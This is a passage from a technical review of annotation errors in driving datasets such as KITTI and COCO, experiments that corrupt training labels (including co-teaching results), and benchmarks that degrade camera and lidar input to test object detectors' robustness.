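They reviewed the 200 most suspicious boxes in each of several datasets. In daytime, clear-weather images from BDD100K, another driving dataset, they found 34 errors, 26 of them wrong classes. In KITTI they found 96, and 75 of these were labels on things that were not visible or not there. Typically, the label stayed in place for several frames while a bus hid the object. Such labels may be useful for training a tracker, but an image detector trained on them learns to report a car where only the side of a bus is visible.

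None of the 96 KITTI errors was a missing label, although the later recheck found hundreds of overlooked pedestrians in the same dataset. The ranking seems to explain the difference. In COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, the top 200 included only one missing label, but the team found 125 missing labels when they limited the list to boxes that did not substantially overlap any label. A list of the most suspicious labels is therefore weak evidence of which errors are most common.

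### Comparing confident predictions with labels

The second method checks whether a detector's confident predictions agree with the labels. *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets*, by Chachuła, Łyskawa and colleagues (2022), describes a version called CLOD. The detector has to make predictions for images it was not trained on, because it might simply have memorised the wrong labels in its training images. CLOD then groups labels and predictions that overlap, and the contents of each group suggest what may be wrong:

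| Contents of the group | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Predictions only | Missing label |
| Labels only | Label on something that is not there |
| Labels and predictions of different classes | Wrong class |
| Labels and predictions of the same class | Misplaced box |

CLOD also gives each group a quality score, and reviewers start with the lowest scores. For the labelled class it takes the detector's confidence, and for every other class it takes 1 minus the confidence. It then combines these values, giving the lowest ones the most weight. If an annotator has labelled someone "pedestrian" and the detector gives 0.05 for "pedestrian" and 0.90 for "cyclist", the quality score is about 0.10. With the two confidences swapped, it is about 0.91.

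In tests with artificial errors, CLOD flagged nearly 80% of the altered boxes and fewer than 10% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 2,000 of 100,000 labels were wrong, reviewers would have to separate about 1,600 real errors from up to 9,800 false alarms.

### Learning from simulated errors

A network can also learn to recognise label errors from examples. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025), Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues, some of whom also rechecked KITTI, created these examples by damaging labels that they assumed were correct. Their program alters each label in a dataset with a probability of, for example, 20%. It deletes the label, changes its class or adds an invented object nearby or elsewhere in the image, with equal probability. Because the program records its changes, a network can learn to find them. This network receives the image, the damaged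 labels, an ordinary model's predictions and a map of where the labels and predictions differ. The team then runs it on the original labels to look for real errors.

They tested the method on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with a class for each pixel. The method found 96% of the simulated errors, and 40% of its alarms were correct. It found 70% of the real errors, and 6.6% of its alarms were correct, or about one in 15. Real errors are probably rarer than one label in five, which alone would lower the share of correct alarms. The drop from 96% to 70% suggests that real errors also look different from evenly distributed simulated ones.

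Even the 70% may be too high. The team measured it against 459 real errors that they had found by reviewing what this method and an earlier one flagged, so the 459 exclude any error that both methods missed. The team calls them only a selection.

### Errors that automatic methods miss

The KITTI recheck is a fairer test because people searched the images without relying on a detector's suggestions. With a minimum probability of 0.8, a minimum height of 25 pixels and the "don't care" regions included, it found 330 missing or badly fitting labels. Even with very low confidence thresholds, the common detectors Cascade R-CNN and YOLOX proposed boxes for only 260 and 186 of them. The automatic methods missed up to 44% of the errors, or up to 66% when the test also included smaller and more doubtful pedestrians.

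Penquitt and colleagues attribute this mainly to the detectors, since an automatic method cannot evaluate a box that no detector has proposed. The detectors' training data contained few small pedestrians, and they rarely proposed boxes for them. An automatic audit is therefore likely to miss the same kinds of pedestrian that the annotators missed.

Human checks can also add errors to the labels. When 11 workers answered only the question "Is the object a pedestrian?", they introduced several hundred new errors. In that study, low-quality checks added more errors than they removed.

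### Where annotation errors come from

None of these audits sorted its errors by cause. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (November 2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 specialists from six companies and four research institutes in Europe and identified 18 recurring problems. The interviewees most often mentioned insufficient guidance among the problems affecting accuracy, and ambiguous instructions among those affecting consistency. One said that annotators should not have to read 140 pages of guidelines. Another said that one project's guidelines did not clearly define which pedestrians were "relevant", so annotators interpreted the word differently.

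Lapses come closest to random noise. A tired annotator may choose the wrong class from a menu or miss an object, and a second annotator is unlikely to make the same mistake. But the many small pedestrians overlooked in KITTI suggest that lapses are not evenly distributed either.

Unclear instructions are more likely to cause the same error repeatedly. If the guidelines do not explain how to tell a car from a van, annotators will confuse those two classes, which is closer to pair noise than to symmetric noise. One interviewee described a list of classes from the United States that did not include trams, so annotators could not have labelled any tram correctly. Software that suggests labels in advance can have a similar effect. Another interviewee said that annotators trusted it too much and approved its suggestions without proper checking, which turns the software's errors into training labels.

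A developer can partly separate the two by giving the same images to several annotators. Disagreements help reveal careless mistakes and vague instructions, but if an instruction leads every annotator to the same wrong label, they will agree and the error will go unnoticed.

Saeeda and colleagues conclude that annotation errors "are not random or isolated incidents". Their interviews support this as a description of how the work is organised, but the researchers did not count wrong labels. Interviewees may also remember a recurring problem more easily than thousands of unrelated slips. Several of the 18 problems, such as a lack of feedback to annotators, are causes of errors rather than errors. The share of wrong labels in driving data that is random therefore remains unknown.

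### Ambiguous pedestrians

Some objects have no clearly correct label. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons. In some images, darkness, distance, blur or a parked car makes it impossible to tell whether something is a person. In others, the person is easy to see, but the class definitions do not determine the label. A common rule is that someone on a bicycle or scooter with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian, and someone with both feet on the vehicle is a rider. This rule covers a cyclist waiting at a red light, unless her feet are hidden from the camera. More rules would cover more cases, but Schwirten and colleagues warn that annotators cannot remember an ever longer list, so the instructions start to cause errors.

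They measure ambiguity by asking annotators whether an object is a human being:

α = 1 − (1 − u)·|2y − 1|,

where u is the share of annotators who cannot tell and y is the share of "yes" among the other answers. If everyone answers "yes", α is 0. If six of 11 annotators answer "yes", three "no" and two cannot tell, α is 0.73. The team used a model to estimate these answers for EuroCity Persons, a large pedestrian dataset, because the published data contain only one final label per object.

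Deleting the most ambiguous examples disproportionately removes people who are partly hidden behind something. A detector that Schwirten and colleagues trained without these examples did worse on such people, although it did better on most others.

Ambiguity also explains part of the wide range in the KITTI results. Raising the minimum probability from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the number of overlooked pedestrians from 228 to 97, so the workers' answers left considerable doubt in more than half of the 228 cases. Some of that doubt may have been about what a person was doing rather than whether anyone was there. For braking decisions, confusing a standing person with a seated one matters much less than confusing a person with a shadow.

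### Private data and the danger of an error

Companies train their cars on private data, and may check its labels more carefully than those in public datasets are checked. At Toyota, specialists audited the labels that outside firms supplied, and Kang and colleagues report that a detector trained on the audited data performed better than one trained on Lyft's. But private labels can also be poor. Schubert and colleagues searched a company's private photographs of cars for unlabelled parts, such as doors and mirrors, and found that 194 of the 200 most suspicious boxes were real omissions. Those photographs were not for self-driving, and neither example gives an error rate for a production car's training data.

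The number of errors does not measure danger either. An object hidden behind a bus for ten frames can add ten errors to a count, while the motorcycle that passed close to Toyota's car adds one missing track. Fixy can use an object's distance from the car, which helps reviewers find the more serious omissions first. But omitting a nearby object from the labels may have no effect if the detector has learned to recognise such objects from thousands of other examples.

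The KITTI results also show how much wrong labels can distort a test. In the default setting, a perfect detector would report the 228 overlooked pedestrians as well as the 896 labelled ones. Even if every original label were correct, a test against those labels would count the 228 as false detections, so only 80% of the perfect detector's reports would be scored as right. A detector that had learned to overlook the same people would score better.

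## Experiments that corrupt the training labels

To measure how much wrong training labels worsen a detector, researchers corrupt a known share of a dataset's labels, train a detector on the result and compare it with one trained on the original labels. Audits count wrong labels but don't measure this effect. The researchers treat the original labels as correct, although audits have found many errors in the labels of KITTI and other datasets.

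### Five kinds of noise in KITTI

In *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data*, Chadwick and Newman (2019) ran an early experiment of this kind on driving data. They trained a small detector from scratch on 5,985 KITTI images and tested it on 1,122 others. With the original labels, its average precision (AP) for cars was 0.629. They then repeated the training with five kinds of label noise, each at two levels.

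| Noise in the training labels | The probability applies to | AP at 25% | AP at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class for every object in the image | Each image | 0.506 | 0.385 |
| Shifted and resized boxes | Each label | 0.577 | 0.502 |
| One invented box | Each image | 0.560 | 0.587 |
| Missing boxes | Each label | 0.593 | 0.518 |
| Shifted, invented and missing boxes together | As above | 0.457 | 0.317 |

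Wrong classes did more damage than any other single kind of noise, but Chadwick and Newman used pair noise, which replaced each class in the affected images with the next one on the list. At a 50% noise rate, a car is as likely to have the wrong label as the right one, so even an ideal learner could not tell which class is correct. Symmetric noise at the same rate would divide the wrong labels among several classes, and "car" would still be the most common label for cars. The 0.385 result is therefore weak evidence of how random class errors affect a detector.

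AP was 0.027 higher with twice as many invented boxes, and there is no obvious reason why more invented boxes should help. The rise may be chance, since two training runs on the same data can give slightly different detectors. Chadwick and Newman report one figure for each setting, so the size of this variation is unknown. If chance can change AP by 0.027, the loss of 0.036 from 25% missing boxes is hard to distinguish from chance.

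Adding invented boxes was also a much milder form of noise than deleting half of all boxes. KITTI has about five labelled objects per image, so one invented box in every second image adds only one false label for every ten or eleven original ones.

### Co-teaching

Chadwick and Newman then tried to reduce the damage with co-teaching, a method other researchers had developed for classifying whole images. Like loss inspection, it treats a high loss as a sign of a wrong label. It does this during training, because networks usually learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions. The method works only while wrong labels are a minority.

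Co-teaching trains two networks on the same batches of images. In each batch, each network selects the images on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on those. Neither network discards any images at first, but the discarded share grows until it matches the developer's estimate of the share of labels that are wrong. With an estimate of 25% and a batch of 32 images, each network would eventually pass 24 images to the other.

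One street image may contain ten good labels and one bad one, so Chadwick and Newman wanted to discard individual objects rather than whole images. Ranking all objects together by loss made training unstable, because the two networks could predict background everywhere and discard every labelled car as an error without penalty. Chadwick and Newman therefore ranked three parts of the loss separately: the classes of labelled objects, the background regions and the positions of boxes. This kept some labelled objects in every step of training.

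| Noise | No correction | Standard co-teaching | Per-object co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong classes, 25% | 0.506 | 0.617 | 0.613 |
| Wrong classes, 50% | 0.385 | 0.342 | 0.456 |
| Combined box noise, 25% | 0.457 | 0.527 | 0.666 |
| Combined box noise, 50% | 0.317 | 0.368 | 0.605 |

The per-object version of co-teaching raised the score from 0.317 to 0.605, close to the score with clean labels. Standard co-teaching reached only 0.368. One result, 0.666, is higher than the clean score, but Chadwick and Newman report that this advantage did not appear in wider measures of performance. When half of the images had wrong classes, standard co-teaching made the detector worse.

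The researchers knew how much noise they had added in these tests, but a developer with real data has to estimate it. Chadwick and Newman suggest inspecting labels by hand and trying several settings.

A high loss also does not prove that a label is wrong. A correctly labelled pedestrian half hidden by a parked car may have a high loss because the training data contain few similar examples. Co-teaching could discard that label and leave the detector less able to recognise such pedestrians, the same side effect that Schwirten and colleagues found when they left out ambiguous pedestrians. The KITTI tests could not reveal this because they scored only cars.

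### Automatic labels and noisy test sets

Chadwick and Newman also tested co-teaching on real label errors. They recorded their own drives and had an existing detector label the vehicles in images from a wide-angle camera and a zoom camera. They then transferred the labels from the zoom images to the wide-angle images, because distant vehicles are easier to detect when zoomed in. The automatic labels had obvious errors. In one published example, the car immediately in front has no bounding box.

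They trained on 17,553 of these images and tested against automatic labels for 5,015 others and hand-drawn labels for a small subset of those 5,015.

| Training method | AP, automatic test labels | AP, hand-labelled subset |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.528 | 0.302 |
| Standard co-teaching | 0.517 | 0.321 |
| Per-object co-teaching | 0.555 | 0.327 |

The drop from 0.528 to 0.302 combines the effect of noisy test labels with that of a harder test, and these results cannot separate them. The automatic labels may have inflated the detector's score, since the detector may have learned to overlook the same vehicles as the automatic labeller. But the person who labelled the subset by hand could consult the zoom images and marked many very small vehicles, which are harder to detect. Hand-labelling the same images with the same minimum vehicle size would have separated the two effects.

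The two tests also give different results for standard co-teaching, which appears to do slightly worse than no correction when scored against automatic labels but slightly better when scored against hand-drawn ones. A developer with only the automatic labels might have rejected a useful method, although both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Per-object co-teaching improved AP by 0.025 on the hand-labelled subset, compared with 0.288 in the hardest KITTI test. Automatic labelling may explain part of the difference. A detector used as a labeller tends to repeat its mistakes on similar objects, and a network can learn a repeated mistake early, so the wrong labels have a low loss. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) applies the method to labels produced by vision-language models, which process both images and text. On several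 datasets, it reports better accuracy than training directly on those labels, and further gains from adding even a few labels known to be correct.

A more controlled comparison changes only the test labels. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers relabel seven object classes in KITTI, including in regions that the original annotators had marked "don't care". The number of labeled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348. The detector RT-DETR-L, trained on the original labels, scored 0.785 against the original test labels and 0.273 against the new ones. The score of Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that the team had not adapted to KITTI, rose from 0.292 to 0.394. It moved from fourth to first among the six detectors tested, although the team describes rankings as largely stable across its four datasets.

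RT-DETR-L had learned KITTI's labelling patterns as well as its objects, and following those patterns raised its score on the original test. Some of them, such as the "don't care" regions, are conventions rather than errors. The lower score is also a poor measure of safety, since most of the added objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together. But it does show that a detector can score well by reproducing the gaps in its training labels.

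Noisy test labels can lower a detector's score as well as raise it. On the street scenes of Cityscapes, all six detectors scored higher against the new labels than against the old ones. In *Noise Aware Evaluation of Object Detectors*, Llerena (2025) calculated how far misplaced box corners could shift AP on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and concluded that it can be considerably too high or too low.

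### Several kinds of noise at once

In *Universal Noise Annotation*, Ryoo, Jo and colleagues (2023) tested symmetric class noise, which Chadwick and Newman had not tested. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, reached an AP of 0.374 on COCO with clean labels. COCO's version of AP requires more accurate boxes than many other versions, so its scores are not comparable with those for KITTI.

Symmetric class noise at a rate of 20% lowered AP from 0.374 to 0.350. At the same rate, AP fell less with misplaced boxes (0.354), missing boxes (0.361) and invented boxes (0.365). All four types of noise together lowered AP by 0.108, to 0.266, which is more than the 0.066 sum of their separate losses. At 40%, AP was 0.010.

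Compounding errors explain part of this collapse. A real object must escape three of the four kinds of noise to keep a correct, well-placed label. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.8³, or 51%, at 20% noise and 0.6³, or 22%, at 40%. The choice of detector also mattered. The most accurate one in the study scored 0.490 with clean labels and still scored 0.155 at 40% noise.

Ryoo and colleagues also tested a training method that concentrates on high-loss examples, roughly the opposite of co-teaching. It improved AP slightly with clean labels, from 0.374 to 0.377, but reduced it from 0.266 to 0.253 with all four kinds of noise at 20%. High-loss examples include both difficult objects and wrong labels, so changing their weight in training affects both.

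Their benchmark uses equal rates of each kind of noise, but real labels have a different mixture. In the four datasets that Penquitt and colleagues relabelled in 2026, missing boxes far outnumbered wrong classes, which affected at most 2.6% of the original labels. Which kind of noise does the most harm also depends on the objects. *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (2024) reports that missing labels lowered AP by less than 0.02 even at a 60% rate, while 30% box noise nearly halved it. A shift of a few pixels can move a box completely off a tiny object, and distant pedestrians are also tiny in a car's camera images.

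### Symmetric noise in lidar data

*Exploring Single Domain Generalization of LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation under Imperfect Labels* (Kong, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies lidar segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every point instead of drawing boxes. The researchers added symmetric noise to the training labels of SemanticKITTI, a lidar dataset, and left the test labels unchanged. The score for each class, intersection over union (IoU), is the number of points the network correctly gives that class, divided by the number that have the class in the labels, the predictions or both.

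The mean over ten classes was 58.1% with clean labels and 54.8% with 5% noise, but it fell to 33.0% with 10% noise. This drop is surprising because, in theory, the correct class should still rank highest under such mild symmetric noise. The scores for individual classes help explain the drop.

| Symmetric noise | Mean | Car | Pedestrian | Bicycle | Road surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.0% | 91.4% | 30.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
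| 20% | 28.4% | 92.2% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 10.9% | 0.4% | 32.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Much of the fall at 10% noise came from road surface and vegetation, which are among the most common classes in street scenes. Kong and colleagues weighted the loss so that errors on rare classes counted for more. With 10% noise spread over nine wrong classes, 90% of road points have the label "road" and about 1.1% have the label "bicycle". If the loss gives a bicycle label more than 81 times the weight of a road label, an ideal network will classify road points as bicycle. At 5% noise, the weight must be more than 171 times as large for this to happen.

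This would explain the sudden drop between 5% and 10%, and the near-zero score for bicycles, since real bicycles would be lost among false ones. But it is an inference from the published figures, and Kong and colleagues did not test it. If it is right, developers who give pedestrian errors extra weight for safety would also magnify the effect of every patch of road wrongly labelled "pedestrian", and the car could brake for people who are not there.

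At 10% noise, cars scored above 90% and pedestrians about 30%. At 50% noise, pedestrians scored higher than cars. Kong and colleagues give no scores for individual classes with clean labels, so one cannot calculate how much the noise lowered either class's score or tell whether it harmed pedestrians more.

The paper's own training method, DuNe, raised the pedestrian score at 10% noise to 50.8% and the mean to 56.9%, close to the result with clean labels. Part of that gain came from mixing lidar scans to create extra training scenes, not from handling wrong labels. Bicycles still scored only 0.6%, a failure that is not visible in the mean.

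### Tests on pedestrians

Pedestrian detection studies usually report a miss rate, the share of pedestrians the detector fails to find, averaged over settings that allow between one false detection per hundred images and one per image. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing Training Bias via Automated Image Annotation*, deleted 70% of the training labels at random. The miss rate rose from 17.3% to 22.2% on the Caltech pedestrian dataset and from 4.7% to 8.6% on one from the carmaker Daimler. With 10,000 more training images, the Caltech figure fell to 18%.

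Deleting labels at random probably harms training less than real annotation errors do. Xiao and colleagues used about 33 Caltech images per second of video, so a pedestrian in view for one second has about 33 labels. Deleting 70% of labels at random would remove all 33 less than once in 100,000 cases. The network would nearly always train on some correct labels for the same person in almost the same position. Real annotators can overlook an object the whole time it is in view, as the audit of Toyota's data showed.

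Annotators are also more likely to overlook small pedestrians. *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection with Sparsely Annotated Label* (2025) tested the effect by deleting 30% of the labels in the KAIST pedestrian dataset, either at random or with small pedestrians more likely to lose their labels. The miss rate was 13.0% after random deletion and 13.9% after the deletion that favoured small pedestrians. The gap was wider by day, at 14.0% against 15.5%. Xiao and colleagues report that a detector trained only on labelled adults still recognised children accurately, but they give no figures.

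Misplaced boxes can do far more harm than missing ones. Xiao and colleagues simulated labels from a system that locates pedestrians by their phones' Wi-Fi signals. With a median position error of 1.3 metres, the miss rate on Caltech rose above 70%. Such an error can put the box entirely beside the person, so the network learns to classify a patch of street as a pedestrian and the pedestrian as background. With a median error of 16 centimetres and four times as many training images, the miss rate was about 20%.

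*Weakly Supervised Dataset Collection for Robust Person Detection* (2020) reports a milder effect from shifting 30% of boxes, which raised the miss rate only from 23.9% to 24.8%. But those boxes were in the data for pre-training, which developers follow with a second round of training on other data. Shifting every box still raised the miss rate to 38.6%.

Correcting real label errors shows how much they affect a detector, without the question of whether simulated errors are realistic. For *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (2018), researchers relabelled 7,601 training images from the KAIST dataset, whose original labels left out some people and had badly fitting boxes. Training on the new labels reduced detection errors in daytime images by 24%.

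### Do networks tolerate label noise?

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) is an important source for the claim that neural networks can learn despite random labelling errors. The researchers trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The networks still classified more than 90% of test images correctly.

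The network can still learn because the correct label remains the most common one. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, a tenth of them are correct by chance. Of every 101 labels for images of a "3", about 11 are then "3" and about 10 are each of the other digits. A network with enough examples can detect this difference of one percentage point. Rolnick and colleagues found that more noise requires more data. They also found that networks could still learn when the wrong labels favoured easily confused classes.

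A digit classifier only has to rank the right class first for an image that contains exactly one digit. A car's detector also has to find the object and give it a score above the confidence threshold. In *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018), Wu, Bodla and colleagues deleted 30% of the labels in Pascal VOC, another set of everyday photographs, and measured AP at different thresholds. At low thresholds, the detector did nearly as well as one trained on all the labels. The gap widened at higher thresholds because the detector still ranked objects well but gave correct detections lower scores, as theory predicts for missing labels.

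The same effect may explain Chadwick and Newman's AP of 0.518 with half the boxes missing, which they describe as in line with this earlier result. A general fall in scores would not change AP. Ryoo and colleagues also observed lower confidence after training on noisy labels and warn that AP may not fully reflect it. The pedestrian miss rate has the same weakness because it is also an average over many thresholds.

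Wu and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold separately for each class. This can work if the labels used to choose the thresholds are reliable. If they also omit pedestrians, correct detections of the omitted people will count as false positives, and the developer may set the threshold too high.

Together, the experiments support a limited version of the claim. Random errors in a few per cent of labels usually lower average scores only slightly, and more data can make up for many missing labels. The evidence is much weaker for wheelchair users, cyclists and other less common road users, because most of these studies either did not score them separately or reported poor detection of them at every noise level.

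The researchers scored detections in images or lidar scans. They did not test driving, and they used no tracker to fill in missed detections or planner to brake. Removing half the boxes from the training labels lowered the AP of Chadwick and Newman's detector by 0.111. That drop could come entirely from distant parked cars, or it could include a stationary car directly ahead that the detector misses in every frame.

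## Experiments that degrade the sensor input

A detector trained on perfect labels can still fail if a sensor sends it bad data. To measure this, researchers degrade the images or lidar scans given to a trained detector and compare its score with its score on clean data.

### How each sensor fails

Cameras depend on outside light. A low sun can wash out part of an image, darkness makes it noisy, fast movement blurs it, and dirt on the lens blocks part of the view. A camera can also drop a frame, and the software may then process the previous image again.

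Lidar emits its own light, so it works in the dark, but it depends on its pulses reflecting back to the sensor. *INTACT* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data loss, in which points are missing, from data corruption, in which points appear in the wrong place. Rain, snow and fog cause both, because droplets and snowflakes weaken the pulse and reflect some of it early, which creates points in mid-air. Smoke, the subject of a recall by the robotaxi company Zoox, affects lidar similarly and also obscures camera images.

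Radar waves are much longer than light waves and pass through fog, smoke and most rain. But radar gives only a coarse picture, and metal surfaces such as guardrails can produce echoes where there is no object. None of the experiments below degrades a radar, so they don't show how well radar would make up for the other sensors.

| Fault | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Electronic noise, small errors in lidar distances | Changes at random in every frame |
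| Rain and snow | Drops and stray points move between frames, but the shorter range persists |
| Fog and smoke | Shorter range for as long as the car is in them |
| Glare | Until the car turns or the sun moves |
| Dirt on a lens or lidar cover | Until someone or something cleans it |
| Sensors out of alignment | Until someone recalibrates them |
| Dropped frames | One frame, or indefinitely if a cable has failed |

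Sensor misalignment is common on long drives. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) mentions that the team behind ONCE, a driving dataset, had to recalibrate its sensors almost every day.

A tracker has more difficulty following an object through persistent faults than through random ones. Suppose 30 lidar points normally fall on a pedestrian. If the lidar loses each point independently half the time, fewer than five remain in only about one frame in 34,000. If dirt blocks that part of the lidar's view, all 30 are missing in every frame.

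### Five camera models and a stop sign

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (January 2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied how weather and obstructions affect the recognition of a stop sign. They drove a simulated car towards the sign at 48 km/h in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They ran the camera images through five detectors trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR.

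At each distance, the team averaged the five confidence scores for "stop sign", counting scores below 0.20 as zero. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and then stay there. The team also used the standard deviation of the five scores as a measure of disagreement. The stopping distance in metres is

d = v·r/3.6 + v²/(250f),

where v is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. For dry asphalt the team set it at 25.55 metres.

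This test is strict about missed signs. If four models give the sign a score of 0.9 and the fifth misses it, the average is 0.72 and the scenario fails. The test is lenient in rain, though, because the team used the dry-road distance. The team's formula gives 50.7 metres for wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25, so a car that passed the test in rain might still recognise the sign too late to stop.

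The first 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction. Fog and low sun did the most harm. YOLOv8's confidence fell as fog thickened at every level of obstruction, including none. Another 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather and more obstructions. Vassilev and colleagues report that many scenarios passed, but they give no pass rate. They describe some cases in detail:

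| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it stayed above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, sign in full view | Above 0.75 | Well before 25.55 m |
| Clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | 13.5 m |
| Rainy day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | About 0 | 12.5 m |
| Night with rain and fog, same ambulance | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| Heavy rain and fog at dusk, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | 8 m |
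| Clear day, sign with altered colour and texture | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Fog at dusk, same altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The ambulance caused most of the delay in the cases that include it. Night, rain and fog together added only about 2 metres. The altered sign is better evidence of the effect of weather, since fog and dusk reduced the average at the stopping distance from 0.40 to 0.02.

The team also made two real drives, both with a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 25 miles per hour, the average was still zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres. At 10 miles per hour, it rose above 0.75 at 28 metres, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. The drives support the simulated results for obstructions, but neither tested bad weather.

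### Training on corrupted lidar scans

A developer can try to prepare a detector for bad data by including such data in its training. Han, Shen and colleagues tested this in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026) with six types of corruption: missing points, extra points, small random shifts in position, stray background points, rain and snow. Each scan in the KITTI and ONCE datasets received one type, at the fourth of five levels of severity.

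The team tested two lidar detectors, PointRCNN and SECOND, and retrained them on equal numbers of clean and corrupted scans. The table gives AP for cars. The last column is the share of the lost AP that retraining recovered.

| Dataset and detector | Original, clean | Original, corrupted | Retrained, clean | Retrained, corrupted | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, PointRCNN | 0.807 | 0.610 | 0.800 | 0.647 | 19% |
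| KITTI, SECOND | 0.816 | 0.622 | 0.780 | 0.678 | 29% |
| ONCE, PointRCNN | 0.438 | 0.250 | 0.435 | 0.322 | 38% |
| ONCE, SECOND | 0.687 | 0.359 | 0.697 | 0.463 | 32% |

Retraining recovered a fifth to two-fifths of the score lost to corruption. It lowered the score on clean scans by up to 0.036, although in one case that score rose slightly. The order of the training scans also affected the results. In one comparison, starting with the scans that corruption affected least, rather than using a random order, raised PointRCNN's score on corrupted KITTI scans from 0.649 to 0.671 and its score on clean scans from 0.796 to 0.821.

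The benefit of retraining depended heavily on distance. For PointRCNN on ONCE, it recovered 62% of the loss within 30 metres but only 1% beyond 50. Retraining cannot restore points the sensor never recorded, and distant objects have few points to begin with. A car in town can often stop within 30 metres, but at motorway speed it has to detect a stationary vehicle from much farther away.

Han and colleagues do not report pedestrian results for retraining alone. Their full method, which also shrinks the network, raised SECOND's pedestrian AP on corrupted KITTI scans from 0.369 to 0.377 but lowered it on clean scans from 0.512 to 0.450. Based on those figures, the method would improve average AP only if more than 88% of scans were corrupted. The smaller network may account for some of the drop on clean scans.

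These tests also favour retraining, because the test scans had the same six types of corruption, at the same severity, as the training scans. Han and colleagues also do not report a separate score for each type. Darabi and colleagues tested lost and displaced points separately, on KITTI. With half of the points missing, the pedestrian score of a detector called TED fell from 0.814 to 0.739. With random noise in the points' positions, it fell to 0.405. Training on progressively harder corruption raised these two scores to 0.772 and 0.512. Before such training, another detector, CenterFormer, scored 0.780 on clean scans, 0.728 with half the points and 0.392 with noise. Detectors seem to recognise a person more easily when points are missing than when they are displaced.

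### Camera, lidar and fused detectors

Corruption benchmarks apply a standard set of faults to a public dataset so that researchers can compare detectors. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), an early one for cameras, defines 15 corruptions at five severities and asks researchers not to train on any of them. Dong and colleagues later designed 27 corruptions for cameras, lidar or both. They created the benchmarks KITTI-C and nuScenes-C by applying these corruptions to KITTI and to nuScenes, a dataset with six cameras and a lidar.

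Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, published results in September 2026 for a detector that fuses camera and lidar data, along with versions that use only one sensor. These are their nuScenes-C scores, averaged over ten classes of object and five severities:

| Fault | Camera only | Lidar only | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
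| None | 0.533 | 0.651 | 0.705 |
| Snow | 0.510 | 0.650 | 0.690 |
| Fog | 0.511 | 0.639 | 0.680 |
| Strong sunlight | 0.522 | 0.650 | 0.686 |
| Random bad pixels in the camera | 0.479 | Unaffected | 0.672 |
| Random shifts in lidar points | Unaffected | 0.598 | 0.599 |
| Lidar loses part of its field of view | Unaffected | 0.473 | 0.473 |
| One sensor repeats its last frame | Not tested | Not tested | 0.599 |

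The fused detector lost little accuracy in simulated weather, but its image model had already been trained on the benchmark's corruption types, which the 2019 benchmark's rules would not have allowed. On KITTI-C, a version with a general-purpose image model scored 0.870 for cars in clean data and 0.568 in simulated rain. The version pretrained on the corruptions scored 0.881 and 0.868. The table therefore shows how well a detector can handle faults its developers anticipated, and is much weaker evidence about unexpected ones.

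### When one bad sensor misleads the rest

Fusion helps most when one sensor is working properly and the network relies on it. In Song and colleagues' results, the fused detector still scored higher than lidar alone when the camera had bad pixels. But when the lidar lost part of its view, the fused detector scored 0.473, lower than the 0.533 the camera-only version would have scored.

A lidar takes time to sweep around the car, so software corrects the points for the car's own movement. In a more extreme case from their older results, Dong and colleagues added small errors to this correction, and the scores of three fused detectors fell from between 0.642 and 0.685 on clean nuScenes data to between 0.090 and 0.319. BEVFormer, a camera-only detector in the same study, scored 0.417 on clean images, which this fault does not affect.

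For example, suppose a network gives lidar a weight of 0.7 and the camera a weight of 0.3. If the camera's score for a pedestrian is 0.9 and a faulty lidar's is 0.1, the combined score is 0.34, and a system with a confidence threshold of 0.5 discards the detection. With the weights reversed, the score would be 0.66, and the system would keep it. Real networks combine thousands of internal values instead of two scores, but they also learn how much to rely on each sensor, usually from data in which both work.

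Relying on the camera instead makes a detector vulnerable to camera noise. Of the three fused detectors, FUTR3D did best with the distorted lidar but lost the most from camera noise, 12.9% on average. TransFusion lost only 2.5% from camera noise but had the lowest score with the distorted lidar.

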